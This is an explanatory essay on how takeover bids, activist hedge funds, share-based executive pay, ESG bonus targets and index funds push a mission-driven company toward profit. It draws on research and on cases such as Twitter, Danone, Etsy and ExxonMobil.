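Boards that can refuse a bid may still accept it. In April 2022 Elon Musk, who already owned about 9% of Twitter, offered $54.20 a share, which valued the company at about $44 billion. The offer was 38% above the share price before his stake became public. The day after the offer, the board adopted a poison pill with a 15% threshold. Twitter also had a staggered board, so its directors had the same two defences that had protected Airgas. Ten days after adopting the pill, once Musk had arranged the financing, they agreed to sell at his original price.

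The directors called the sale the best outcome for shareholders. When technology shares fell and Musk tried to withdraw, they sued in Delaware to make him complete the purchase, which he did in October. The agreement protected the pay and benefits of employees who stayed for a year but did not limit layoffs, much like most of the agreements Bebchuk and colleagues studied. Musk dismissed the chief executive immediately and about half the staff within days.

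Musk was not the kind of bidder Manne had in mind. On the day of the offer, he said he did not care about the economics of the purchase and described his aim as protecting free speech. Hart and Zingales's model does not include a buyer who pays full price to pursue a cause, but someone rich enough can do it. The board based its decision on what shareholders would receive, so a buyer with any purpose could gain control by offering a high enough price.

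Boards of companies with a much stronger public mission have also agreed to sell, as Ben & Jerry's did to Unilever in 2000. A group led by Musk bid for OpenAI's assets in 2025, but the offer went to the board of a nonprofit, which had no shareholders to pay, and the board rejected it.

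## What do activist hedge funds do to a company that gives up profit?

An activist hedge fund buys a small stake in a company and then lobbies the directors and the other shareholders. It doesn't need the billions of dollars or the board's consent that buying the whole example company would require. A fund that buys 5% of the company at $80 a share pays $400 million. If the directors then end the mission spending and the price returns to $100, the fund gains $100 million.

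The other shareholders gain $1.9 billion and pay nothing toward the campaign. Grossman and Hart showed that such free-riding can defeat a takeover bid, but an activist doesn't need other shareholders to sell their shares. Poison pills are also less of an obstacle to activists, because their stakes are usually smaller. Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2008) found in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* that the fund's stake peaked at 9.1% in the median campaign, well below the 15% that would have triggered Twitter's pill.

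Gantchev (2012), in *The Costs of Shareholder Activism*, estimated that a campaign ending in a proxy contest costs the activist $10.71 million on average. At the example company, the fund would keep about $89 million of its gain after that cost. Each $10 million cut from yearly mission spending would add $5 million to the value of the fund's 5 million shares. A fund certain of winning could cover its costs by ending about $21 million a year in mission spending. With an even chance of winning, it would need to target about $43 million a year. By comparison, managers facing only the threat of a takeover could spend about $150 million.

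Small companies have more protection. At a company one-tenth the size, a 5% stake would gain only $10 million, less than the contest would cost. Gantchev found that costs used up more than two-thirds of activists' returns and left the average activist with almost nothing, although the most successful quarter of activists did well. Funds therefore have good reason to settle early.

### From the first purchase to the vote

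American law requires an activist that acquires more than 5% of a company's shares to disclose its stake and purpose to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, on a form called Schedule 13D. The filing deadline fell from ten days to five business days in 2024. At very large companies, funds often campaign with less than 5%.

Most activist hedge funds begin by talking with the company. Brav and colleagues studied 1,059 campaigns from 2001 to 2006, and in 48% of them the fund made no specific demand beyond better value for shareholders. Fewer than 30% involved open hostility, such as a lawsuit or a threatened proxy contest. The funds got at least part of what they wanted about two-thirds of the time.

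Pirate Capital ran one of the hostile campaigns, at James River Coal. The fund disclosed a 7.9% stake in November 2005. In February it wrote to the company that senior managers were "simply not up to the task", and demanded that the board consider a sale and remove its poison pill. The board hired a bank to look for bidders in March, and the shares rose more than 10% that day. Pirate then demanded board seats. In August the company gave it three, and Pirate withdrew the proposals it had planned to put to shareholders.

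If talks fail, the fund can nominate its own board candidates and ask shareholders to elect them. Most shareholders vote by returning a proxy card instead of attending the annual meeting. Until 2022, each side sent out a card listing its own candidates, and shareholders generally had to pick one card. The SEC's universal proxy rule, which covers meetings held after August 2022, requires both sides to list every candidate on their cards.

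Suppose the example company has nine directors and a fund nominates three people. Shareholders can now vote for any nine of the twelve candidates, and the nine with the most votes win. A shareholder who is mostly happy but blames the chair for the mission spending can vote to replace the chair and keep the other eight. The rule makes it easier for a fund to win one seat, but one new director cannot end the spending alone.

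*Counting the cost of a proxy fight* (Booth, 2025) reports that the rule has also made contests more expensive, because both sides now campaign over individual directors. In the 2025 season, companies expected to spend an average of $4.6 million on each contest and activists $1.8 million, both nearly triple the 2015 figures. Gantchev's estimate is higher because it covers the whole campaign, including the negotiations before the contest. Elliott Management's 2025 campaign at the oil refiner Phillips 66 cost about $33 million and won the fund two of the four board seats up for election. A fund that spent that much to restore the example company's shares to $100 would still keep two-thirds of its gain.

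Activists who settled in 2025 spent an average of $700,000, while those who won at least one board seat spent nearly $5 million. Some withdraw without getting a seat. In May 2025 Engine Capital called off its campaign at the ride-hailing company Lyft after Lyft agreed to buy back more of its own shares.

### Do the companies become more valuable?

Share prices usually jump when an activist appears. Brav and colleagues found that targets' shares outperformed the market by 7 to 8% from 20 trading days before the activist disclosed its stake to 20 days after, and did not lose the gain in the following year. The gain was largest when the activist pushed for a sale of the company. A 7% rise would take the example company from $80 to $85.60, which is what investors would pay if they saw a 28% chance of a return to $100.

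In the year after an activist hedge fund disclosed its stake, average chief executive pay fell by about $1 million, and the share of companies replacing their chief executive was almost ten percentage points higher than normal.

*The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) found that companies targeted by activists moved closer to their industry's average performance over the next five years. It used 2,040 disclosures from 1994 to 2007 to test the argument, made notably by the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton, that activists raise the share price by cutting things a company will later need. One measure was Tobin's Q, which is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by the value of both in its accounts. Targets' Q was 0.47 below the industry average in the year of the campaign and 0.14 below five years later. Their return on assets went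 from 2.5 percentage points below the industry average to 0.4 below. The initial rise in share prices, about 6%, did not reverse over the five years.

These results count against the claim that activists usually ruin companies. They are weaker evidence that activists improve companies, because those that have fallen behind often recover anyway. Suppose two companies each trade at $60 when their rivals trade at $100, and a fund targets only one. If that company rises to $80 and the other to $85, the target has improved, but activism does not look like the reason.

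In *Hedge Fund Activism And Long-Term Firm Value* (2015), Martijn Cremers and three co-authors matched activists' targets with companies that had performed just as badly but had not attracted an activist, and found that the targets' value improved less. In a later version of the work, described by Benefits Canada, they attributed the good returns to activists' skill at picking shares.

Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang anticipated part of this objection. Their results held when they controlled for past performance, and they point out that an investor who expected a recovery anyway could buy the shares and skip the expense of a campaign. Activists' willingness to pay for campaigns is a good reason to think they believe they make a difference, but it doesn't show that they are right, especially as Gantchev found that the average campaign was barely profitable.

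deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, raised a different problem, which is that earlier averages gave tiny companies as much weight as huge ones. If a $22 million company gains 50% and a $10 billion company loses 1%, the average return is 24.5%, but shareholders as a group have lost $89 million.

DeHaan and colleagues studied 1,964 activist hedge fund campaigns from 1994 to 2011. The average return over two years was 5.9%, but it came mainly from the smallest fifth of targets, which were worth $22 million on average. The other four-fifths returned −1.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers matched targets with companies whose profitability had been following the same trend, they found no improvement in operating performance. They also found no evidence of harm to shareholders.

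The clearest gains came from acquisitions. Other firms acquired 19% of the companies that activists targeted, and those companies returned 26.4% over two years, weighted by size. This matters for a company with a mission because an activist with 5% of the shares can prompt a sale that no hostile bidder could have forced, and boards that sell rarely protect anyone except shareholders and executives.

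These studies are a poor guide to how a campaign would affect the example company's share price. Their targets tended to lag behind other companies in the same industry, and a fund cannot make a business more competitive just by winning an argument. The example company's managers, by contrast, could recover the $200 million by no longer spending it. Research on what targets stop paying for is a better guide.

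*The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Baker, 2021) compared companies targeted by activist hedge funds with similar companies. It found no gain in operating performance, but higher payouts to shareholders, less investment and fewer employees. Activists therefore seem able to move money from other uses to shareholders, whether or not the business improves.

### What happens to social aims

DesJardine and Durand (2020), in *Disentangling the effects of hedge fund activism*, directly examined social performance at 1,324 companies that activists targeted between 2000 and 2016. In their summary, they report that the targets' social performance was 18% lower after two years and 25% lower after five. By the fifth year, the targets had also cut 7% of their jobs and 9% of their research spending.

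HEC Paris, Durand's business school, describes the 25% as a gap between targets and similar companies. The companies without an activist were improving over the same years, so some of the gap reflects progress that targets failed to make rather than programmes they cut. That difference matters for a company already spending $200 million a year on a mission.

DesJardine and Durand also found that targets' value rose 7.7% in the first year and then fell to 9.7% below its starting level by the fifth. This contradicts Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, and the evidence is too divided to say that activists sacrifice long-term value. DesJardine and Durand's main example is the oil company Hess, where Elliott won three board seats in 2013. Shareholders were up 48% by August 2014 but down 5% by February 2020. The example doesn't settle the question, because the price of oil collapsed in between.

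Activand hedge funds might also be more likely to target responsible companies. DesJardine, Marti and Durand (2020) argue in *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms* that funds take a strong social record as a sign that managers tolerate waste. They tested this on American campaigns from 2000 to 2016, of which there were 506 according to Marti's RSM article *Why activist hedge funds are a problem for CSR*. A company with a social score two standard deviations above average had a 5% chance of becoming a target, compared with 3% for an average company, according to Institutional Investor's *Activist Hedge Funds Can Smell Greenwashing Study Finds*. The effect was weaker in industries where high scores were common.

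That is a large relative increase, but 95 out of 100 such companies still were not targeted. The scores also don't measure mission spending, since a company can earn a high score with policies that pay for themselves.

Pressure for profit can reduce some harms. Akey and Appel (2020), in *Environmental Externalities of Activism*, found that chemical emissions at targets' plants fell by 17% after campaigns. They attribute the drop to lower production rather than to spending on pollution control. Total emissions fell by 17% and emissions per unit by 8%, which implies that output fell by about 10%. If competitors made up the lost output, total pollution fell by less than 17%, and perhaps not at all. The activists were not trying to reduce pollution, so the benefit would probably disappear wherever polluting was cheaper.

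### Danone and Etsy

Danone, the French maker of yoghurt and Evian water, adopted the legal status of a purpose-driven company in June 2020, with more than 99% of votes cast in favour. According to the business school IMD, Danone's chairman and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, said the company had "toppled the statue of Milton Friedman", the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

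Danone was already doing badly. Demand for its yoghurt and bottled water weakened in the pandemic, as Bloomberg Law's *Q1 Activist Plays Targeted Foreign Firms, Toppled CEO* (2021) describes. In 2020 Danone's shares lost about a quarter of their value and its comparable sales fell 1.5%, while comparable sales at its rival Nestlé grew 3.6%. In November Faber announced plans to cut up to 2,000 jobs.

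News emerged in January 2021 that Bluebell Capital, a small London fund, wanted Faber replaced. Artisan Partners, an American investment firm with about 3% of the shares, soon joined it. On 1 March the board offered a compromise in which Faber would give up the chief executive's job but stay on as chairman. Bluebell rejected it in a letter to the board, according to Reuters' *Danone Shares Edge Up After Faber Drops CEO Role Following Investor Pressure* (2021). Faber's reorganisation had also divided the company's leadership. His removal never went to a shareholder vote. ESM Magazine reports that the directors voted him out barely two weeks after backing the compromise.

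Poor performance probably explains most of Faber's removal. The activists complained about returns and did not ask Danone to give up its mission, which stayed in its statutes. Bluebell's chairman called for a new chief executive who could combine shareholder value with Danone's social and environmental commitments, according to *Danone board ousts boss Faber after activist pressure*. Marti sees the case as an example of funds attacking a leader in social responsibility. But by the study's own figures, such a company would still face three-fifths of its risk of a campaign if its social record were average, and Danone's weak results must have added to that risk. Its mission may have made Faber an easier target, but he would probably have kept his job if Danone had been growing as fast as Nestlé.

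Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, kept less of its mission. The nonprofit B Lab had certified it as a B Corp, meaning that it met B Lab's social and environmental standards. Etsy went public at $16 a share in April 2015. Two years later the shares traded at around $11, and the company had lost about $30 million in 2016.

On 2 May 2017 black-and-white Capital, a hedge fund that owned about 2% of Etsy's shares, publicly criticised the company's spending and urged its board to consider a sale. The same day, Etsy reported a small quarterly loss, replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with one of its directors, Josh Silverman, and announced 80 job cuts. Two larger investment firms, TPG and Dragoneer, then disclosed stakes. In June Etsy cut about 140 more jobs, which brought the total to more than a fifth of its workforce.

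Silverman also closed the team that oversaw Etsy's social commitments and let the B Corp certification lapse at the end of the year. To keep it, Etsy would have had to become a public benefit corporation, which then required approval from the holders of two-thirds of its shares. The share price had nearly doubled by the end of 2017, and sales growth on the site rose from 14% that year to 21% in 2018.

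Poor performance is enough to explain why Etsy changed its chief executive, and probably most of the job cuts, since a company with losses and a falling share price would have faced pressure to cut costs whatever its values. It explains the loss of the certification less well, because converting would have cost little compared with the payroll, and sales were recovering by the time Silverman decided against it. But Etsy had not converted in the four years since Delaware began to offer the form, so it might have given up the certification without any activist.

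### When activists argue for the environment

An activist needs other shareholders' votes, while a takeover bidder only needs them to sell, whatever they think of the company's mission. In Hart and Zingales's model, shareholders may vote to keep a mission even if they would have sold to a bidder. Shareholders can also use activists' methods to push a company away from profit.

Investor pressure sometimes produces mission spending. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) found that companies facing environmental demands from investors reduced their emissions by spending more on pollution control and on preventing waste, which hurt their financial performance. This change was more deliberate than the one Akey and Appel found.

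It rarely makes sense for a fund to buy shares just to run such a campaign. A fund that bought 5% of the example company at $100 and persuaded it to adopt the mission would lose $100 million. The campaigner must already own the shares for other reasons, as a pension fund does, or expect some other reward.

The best-known environmental campaign avoided this problem by arguing that the company was losing money. In December 2020 a new fund called Engine No. 1 announced that it would nominate four directors at ExxonMobil. The fund owned about 0.02% of the shares, worth roughly $40 million, and expected to spend $30 million on the contest. The shares would have had to rise by 75% to cover that expense, so the fund probably also valued the publicity.

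Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon had wasted money on oil and gas projects, had too few directors with energy experience, and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. Exxon had just lost $22 billion in a year, and its shares had trailed the market for a decade. In May 2021 shareholders elected three of the fund's four candidates, with decisive support from large pension funds and index funds. The universal proxy rule was not yet in effect, so the fund had to persuade shareholders to vote on its proxy card instead of Exxon's.

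Many of those shareholders cared about the climate, but the campaign never asked them to accept a lower return, so the result doesn't show how many would have. Exxon's later decisions suggest that the new directors did not put the climate ahead of profit. In January 2022 it pledged net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but left out the much larger emissions from customers burning its fuel. In October 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, one of the biggest American shale oil producers, for about $60 billion.

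## How does pay in shares change what managers aim for?

An activist fund wants the example company's shares to return to $100 because it owns some of them. Boards give executives the same motive by paying them partly in shares. Jensen and Meckling argued in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that a manager who owns only a small part of a company has little reason to avoid wasting its money. Pay in shares is meant to address this by making managers part-owners.

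### Restricted shares, options and performance shares

Restricted shares vest, or become the executive's own, after a set period, usually three years, and only if the executive still works for the company. A grant of 100,000 restricted shares is worth $10 million if the example company's share price is $100 when they vest, and $8 million if it is $80.

A share option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day the option is granted. An option to buy at $80 pays $20 if the shares reach $100, and nothing if they stay at $80 or fall. Options therefore reward only a rise in the price, while a restricted share keeps some value if the price falls.

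The number of performance shares an executive receives depends on results, usually over three years. Suppose a grant delivers 50,000 shares for barely acceptable results and 200,000 for excellent ones. If the share price is $80 in the first case and $100 in the second, the award is worth $4 million or $20 million. The price is only a quarter higher, but the award is worth five times as much because, as Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017) explain in *Executive Compensation*, good results bring the executive both more shares and more valuable ones. The most common test for long-term awards is total shareholder return, the change in the share price plus dividends. Nearly three-quarters of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, use it, according to Hodgson, Marchis-Mouren and Jones in *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*.

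American companies once paid executives mainly in salaries and annual bonuses. Stock options were negligible until a 1950 tax reform let executives pay a lower rate on some of the gains, and options became common only in the 1980s. Edmans and colleagues report that options rose from 19% of chief executives' pay at S&P 500 companies in 1992 to 49% in 2000. After technology shares crashed, boards switched to restricted and performance shares, which rose from 7% of pay in 2000 to 44% in 2014, while options fell to 16%.

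That shift has continued, with 91% of S&P 500 companies using performance shares in 2026 and 33% using options, down from 47% in 2019, as Randall (2026) reports in *S&P 500 CEO pay hits $17.5M as equity awards reshape executive compensation*. Median total pay for chief executives in 2025 was $17.7 million, according to Associated Press' *How AP and Equilar calculated CEO pay* (2026). The median share award was $10.9 million, cash bonus $2.7 million and salary $1.3 million.

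### What the mission costs the chief executive

A chief executive who owns 1% of the example company has a million shares, and loses $20 million when the mission spending lowers the share price from $100 to $80. Few chief executives of large companies own that much. Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. At that rate, the shareholders' $2 billion loss costs the chief executive $6.5 million. Jensen and Murphy thought this link was so weak that they said American chief executives were paid like bureaucrats.

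Hall and Liebman (1997) disputed that description in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* They pointed out that a small fraction of a huge company is still a lot of money, and found that the link between pay and performance had become two to nearly seven times as strong from 1980 to 1994, depending on the measure. Later figures support both sides. According to Edmans and colleagues, the median S&P 500 chief executive in 2014 gained or lost $3.40 for every $1,000 change in the company's value, almost exactly what Jensen and Murphy had found. But companies had grown so much that this small stake was worth $67 million, so a 20% fall in the share price would have cost the executive $13.4 million.

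Edmans and colleagues suggest looking at the dollar value of an executive's stake when a decision changes the company's value by a percentage, as a reorganisation might, and at the percentage of the company the executive owns when a decision costs a fixed sum, as a corporate jet does. The example company's mission spending is a fixed sum, so the percentage is the better guide, and it is tiny. The chief executive's one-off loss of $6.5 million is equivalent to $650,000 a year at a 10% discount rate. Pay in shares will stop an executive who cares little about the mission from spending on it, but one who would gladly give $650,000 a year to direct $200 million a year to a cause still has reason to keep the mission.

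A founder may tolerate a mission for years and then hand over to a chief executive whose pay rewards ending it. Boards usually set share awards as a dollar amount, so a new chief executive who receives $11 million in shares at $80 gets 137,500 shares. The newcomer lost nothing when the price fell from $100, but gains $2.75 million if ending the mission restores that price. With four such grants, the gain would be $11 million.

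Other employees who own shares, as many at OpenAI do, have the same incentive on a smaller scale. People who have promised to give away most of their wealth, as Anthropic's founders have, personally lose less when the share price falls, but the causes they support receive less.

### When the mission is hard to measure

The mission may need the chief executive's time and attention as well as money, and pay can redirect that time and attention even if the budget stays the same. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is a teacher who spends less time encouraging curiosity because their pay depends on pupils' test scores.

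A simplified version of their model has a chief executive who puts effort *p* into profit and effort *m* into the mission. The board can judge work on profit from the company's results and pays *b* for each unit. It has no way to measure work on the mission and pays nothing for it, but the executive gets satisfaction worth *s* from each unit. Both kinds of work are tiring, and doing more of one makes the other harder. The total cost to the executive is

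½*p*² + ½*m*² + *kpm*

where *k*, a number between 0 and 1, shows how strongly the two tasks compete. The executive works on each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings:

*p* + *km* = *b*

*m* + *kp* = *s*

Solving the two equations for *m* gives

*m* = (*s* − *kb*) ÷ (1 − *k*²)

Raising *b*, the reward for profit, lowers *m*, the effort put into the mission. Suppose *s* is 1 and *k* is ½. When *b* is 1, the executive puts two-thirds of a unit of effort into each task. Raising *b* to 1.5 doubles the effort on profit and halves the effort on the mission. When *b* reaches 2, the executive stops working on the mission, despite caring about it as much as before and though nobody has ordered them to abandon it.

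The board can avoid this by paying managers less for profit. In the example, raising *b* adds two units of effort on profit for every unit it takes from the mission, so owners who value a unit of mission work more than twice as much as a unit of profit work would do better with a lower *b*. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be the best contract when an important part of the job cannot be measured. If the tasks did not compete, *k* would be zero and strong rewards for profit would not harm the mission.

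A company that wants to cut its own pollution can pay managers for each tonne avoided, but one whose mission is to prevent a rare disaster has no similar measure, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether managers were careful or lucky. The board could tie their pay to spending on prevention, but then they would profit from spending the money whether or not it did any good.

The model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. At $3.25 per $1,000, the reward for profit may be too weak to displace many of a manager's other aims. The incentive is stronger if executives also fear losing their jobs over poor results. Jensen and Murphy's estimate includes that risk, but only at its level in the 1970s and 1980s, before activist hedge funds became common.

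### Long-run profit or today's price

A share price depends on profit far into the future, so pay in shares should encourage managers to invest for the long run. If investors believed that spending $200 million a year on safety work would prevent a ruinous accident, the price would rise when managers announced the spending. But investors often can't see what managers are doing or judge whether it will be profitable.

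Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that this can make managers short-sighted even if investors are never fooled. Suppose the example company has no mission and really earns $1 billion a year. Its managers can add $50 million to this year's reported profit by postponing repairs and rushing through sales. Doing so costs $66 million next year, equivalent to $60 million today, so it destroys $10 million of value.

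Investors see only the reported figure, but they know managers inflate profit by $50 million, so they subtract that amount from whatever the company reports. If it reports $1.05 billion, they conclude it earns $1 billion and pay $100 a share. If an honest manager reports $1 billion, they conclude it earns $950 million and pay $95. The manager therefore inflates profit to avoid the lower share price, even though investors correctly adjust for it and shareholders are $10 million worse off.

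The temptation depends on how soon the manager needs a good price. A manager who will keep their shares for ten years can accept a price of $95 now, because later results will reveal the truth, but one about to sell 100,000 shares would lose $500,000 by being honest. In Stein's model, the damage therefore comes from managers' concern for the current price, which vesting dates and takeover threats can both increase.

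John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed some value. 78% would give up some value to make earnings smoother. The survey doesn't show how often executives act on this willingness or how much it costs. The executives also put more weight on their reputations and careers than on their bonuses, so changing their pay might not stop this behaviour. Jensen and Murphy, early advocates of stronger incentives, later argued with Wruck in *Executive Compensation* that managing earnings to satisfy analysts' forecasts erodes a company's integrity and destroys value.

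In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen isolated the effect of pay by studying when chief executives' shares and options vest. Vesting dates usually follow from grants made several years earlier, so they are unlikely to depend on whether the company has good investment opportunities that quarter. They found that research and capital spending grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares and options were due to vest. Companies also gave more optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters.

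In a later study, *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (2022), Edmans, Fang and Allen Huang reported that companies also bought back more shares and announced more acquisitions when chief executives' shares were vesting, and that worse long-run returns followed. If managers had been using these deals to create lasting value, better long-run returns should have followed. The findings therefore make it less likely, as a general explanation, that the chief executives were cutting waste to shareholders' benefit.

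Tying executives' pay to long-term results seems to help companies. In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017), Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal studied shareholder proposals to do this. They compared companies where a proposal narrowly passed with companies where one narrowly failed, because the outcome of a close vote is nearly random. Companies where the proposal passed became more valuable, and later more profitable. They also invested more in innovation and in relations with employees, communities and other groups. These results are weaker evidence about companies whose shareholders overwhelmingly support or oppose such proposals.

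Fewer than 10% of S&P 500 companies make executives wait unusually long for restricted shares, and a three-year wait has become more standard over the past five years, according to Benedict and Sayo (2026) in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season*. More companies may adopt longer waits because ISS, which advises large investors on how to vote, now gives companies credit for making executives wait at least five years before they can sell their shares.

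A longer vesting period protects spending on a mission only if that spending eventually pays for itself. It would help managers who raise wages now to keep good workers later, or who spend on safety and avoid an expensive accident. The example company never recovers its $200 million a year, so the spending reduces its managers' pay whether their shares vest tomorrow or in ten years.

### Bonuses for social and environmental targets

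A board can pay executives directly to pursue goals other than profit. Many companies now base part of executives' pay on environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets, such as lower emissions, fewer workplace injuries or a more diverse staff. The share of S&P 500 companies doing so rose from 57% in the 2020 financial year to 70% in 2021, according to the *2024 ESG + Incentives Report* (Borneman, Mazzoni and colleagues, 2024).

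The share of S&P 500 companies that tie executive pay to environmental, social or governance (ESG) targets reached 77.8% in 2023, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG Performance Metrics in Executive Compensation Strategies*. It has fallen only slightly since then, but companies have dropped some kinds of target. WTW's *Human capital remains key feature in executive incentive plans despite ESG reframing* (2026) reports that 76% still had at least one ESG target in 2025 filings, while the share with diversity targets had fallen from 55% to 34% in a year. Among 80 of the 100 largest companies, none added a sustainability target in 2026 and several removed one, according to proxypro (2026) in *ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?* Coca-Cola shifted the weight it had given sustainability targets to revenue, earnings per share and cash flow. In Britain, the drinks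 company Diageo stopped using sustainability and responsible drinking to decide executives' long-term awards, as Holland (2026) reports in *Diageo pulls ESG measures from long-term exec rewards*.

These targets mostly affect the annual bonus, which is much smaller than the share award. Only 10% of companies in the United States and Canada use them in long-term pay, compared with 70% in Europe, according to Summers, Kuk and colleagues (2026) in *Incentives on responsible business practices and sustainability remain as ESG reframing continues*. When large American companies base a bonus on both financial and non-financial measures, the non-financial ones typically count for about 30%, as Hodgson and Jones report in *What Companies Reward*.

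Suppose the example company's chief executive can earn a bonus of $2.7 million a year, and 30% of it depends on the mission. That portion is $810,000 a year, worth about $3 million today if the executive stays for five years. At Jensen and Murphy's rate, the mission spending costs the executive $6.5 million through the share price, so the bonus reduces the incentive to end the mission but doesn't reverse it.

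In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examine the pay plans of the 100 largest companies and raise two objections to such targets. The first is the problem Holmström and Milgrom described. Targets usually cover a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, so an executive paid to reduce injuries may neglect wages, and workers may end up worse off overall. The second and more important objection is that outsiders often can't tell whether a target was demanding or whether the executive met it, so a friendly board can use the targets to pay the executive more.

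The results give some support to the second objection. Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found in *ESG Overperformance?* that only 2% of companies reported missing all their ESG targets, while executives missed all their financial targets 22% of the time. Meeting the ESG targets was not associated with better ESG scores. Airbnb's executives scored 100% in every category in 2025, and the company then dropped its targets for groups other than shareholders. Payouts also support the objection, but less consistently. Summers and colleagues found in WTW's *ESG metrics and executive pay* (2025) that North American companies paid 128% of the intended amount for ESG measures in annual bonuses and 109% for financial ones, but the two were broadly similar in the previous year's data.

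Some pay targets seem to work. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review, cites research by Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein which found that companies' emissions fell after they linked pay to climate goals, with no detectable effect on operating performance or the share price. This fits the multitask model, because emissions are easier to measure than most social aims. But the companies may have adopted the targets because they already planned to cut emissions.

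The absence of any effect on performance suggests that these companies gave up little profit. In the Center On Executive Compensation's *In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans*, the pay consultant Ira Kay argues that boards use ESG targets because investors want them and because looking after groups other than shareholders is essential to a company's success. If he is right, the targets mostly reward conduct that serves shareholders anyway, and they are weak evidence that boards will pay executives to sacrifice profit.

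### Do executives set their own pay?

In *Pay without Performance* (2004), Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried disputed an assumption behind the argument so far, that boards design pay to serve shareholders. In their account, chief executives use their influence over the directors who set their pay to get more money with fewer conditions. The risk of angering investors restrains them, so they prefer forms of pay that outsiders find hard to notice or value.

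Pay for luck is good evidence for this view. An oil company's profit rises with the price of oil, which its chief executive does not control, so shareholders have little obvious reason to pay extra for it. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), found that chief executives' pay rose as much for a dollar of profit from luck as for any other dollar of profit. The effect was weaker at better-governed companies, as we would expect if executives were taking advantage of weak boards.

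Core, Guay and Thomas, in *Is US CEO Compensation Inefficient*, accept that powerful chief executives get more pay, but argue that their contracts may still be the best shareholders can obtain. They add that Bebchuk and Fried focus on annual pay and overlook the shares and options executives already hold, which tie most chief executives' wealth closely to performance. Competition for talent could also explain high pay. Edmans and colleagues report that a company twice as valuable pays its chief executive roughly a third more, which makes sense if good decisions are worth more at bigger companies. They conclude that neither shareholders' interests nor executives' power fully explains executive pay.

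A 2025 study by Farient Advisors and MIT Sloan found that companies relying heavily on performance shares often had lower returns and paid their chief executives more, although Hodgson and colleagues note that critics contest the result. Research cited by Edmans and colleagues found that only 47% of performance grants reached their target level, which suggests that executives don't simply choose easy targets.

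A 2010 law gave shareholders a regular vote on executives' pay, but the vote does not bind the board. In 2026 shareholders rejected only 1.1% of S&P 500 pay plans, according to Randall. One was at the media company Warner Bros. Discovery, whose shareholders had also voted against its pay plan in 2025. The company then disclosed $165 million in pay for its chief executive, which only 15.6% of votes supported.

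If executives have this much influence, a chief executive devoted to a mission could ask for a high salary and few shares to avoid losing money when the share price falls. Large companies rarely pay their chief executives this way. Whether chief executives got their shares through bargaining power or because boards wanted to motivate them, they become richer when the price rises.

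## Do index funds push companies toward profit?

Index funds, which hold every stock on a published list, own far more of most large companies than the executives do. People invest in these funds to get the market's average return at very low cost, and few of them think about corporate elections. The firms that manage the funds usually cast the votes.

### How three firms came to hold so many votes

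BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three, manage most index fund money. Bebchuk and Hirst (2022), in *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters*, estimated that the Big Three's median combined stake in S&P 500 companies rose from 7.1% in 2000 to 21.9% at the end of 2021. These figures include some funds whose managers choose shares. More recently, Goswami (2025), in *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*, put their share of the whole American stock market at roughly 20%, and *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) put their share of the S&P 500 at 15 to 16%.

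The Big Three grew because savers moved their money into funds, and then from funds that pick shares to cheaper index funds. Smaller rivals struggle to catch up because a large index fund costs less to run per dollar invested and its manager can quickly copy any new product.

The Big Three cast a larger share of the votes than their share of the company, because they consistently vote and many other shareholders don't. Suppose they hold 22 million of the example company's 100 million shares. According to Bebchuk and Hirst, other investors voted an average of 73% of their shares in director elections from 2008 to 2017. At that rate, the other shareholders cast about 57 million votes, and the Big Three cast 28% of the total. If all three back the board, an activist needs about 69% of the other shareholders' votes to win.

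### What a fund manager earns by intervening

An investor who chooses which shares to hold can sell those of a company whose policies they dislike. An index fund has to keep the shares while they are in the index, so its manager can influence the company only by voting or talking with it privately. Index funds drop 16% of their holdings each year, but *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2018) found that they do not use these exits to enforce good governance.

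An index fund manager earns very little from improving a company. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) reports that one of Vanguard's main funds charges investors 0.04% a year and BlackRock's S&P 500 fund charges 0.03%. If a manager who charges 0.04% held 8% of the example company and persuaded it to end its mission spending, the company's value would rise by $2 billion. The fund's investors would gain $160 million, but the manager would earn only $64,000 a year more in fees. At a 10% discount rate, that income is worth $640,000 today, which is less than a proxy contest would cost. An activist hedge fund with a 5% stake would gain $100 million.

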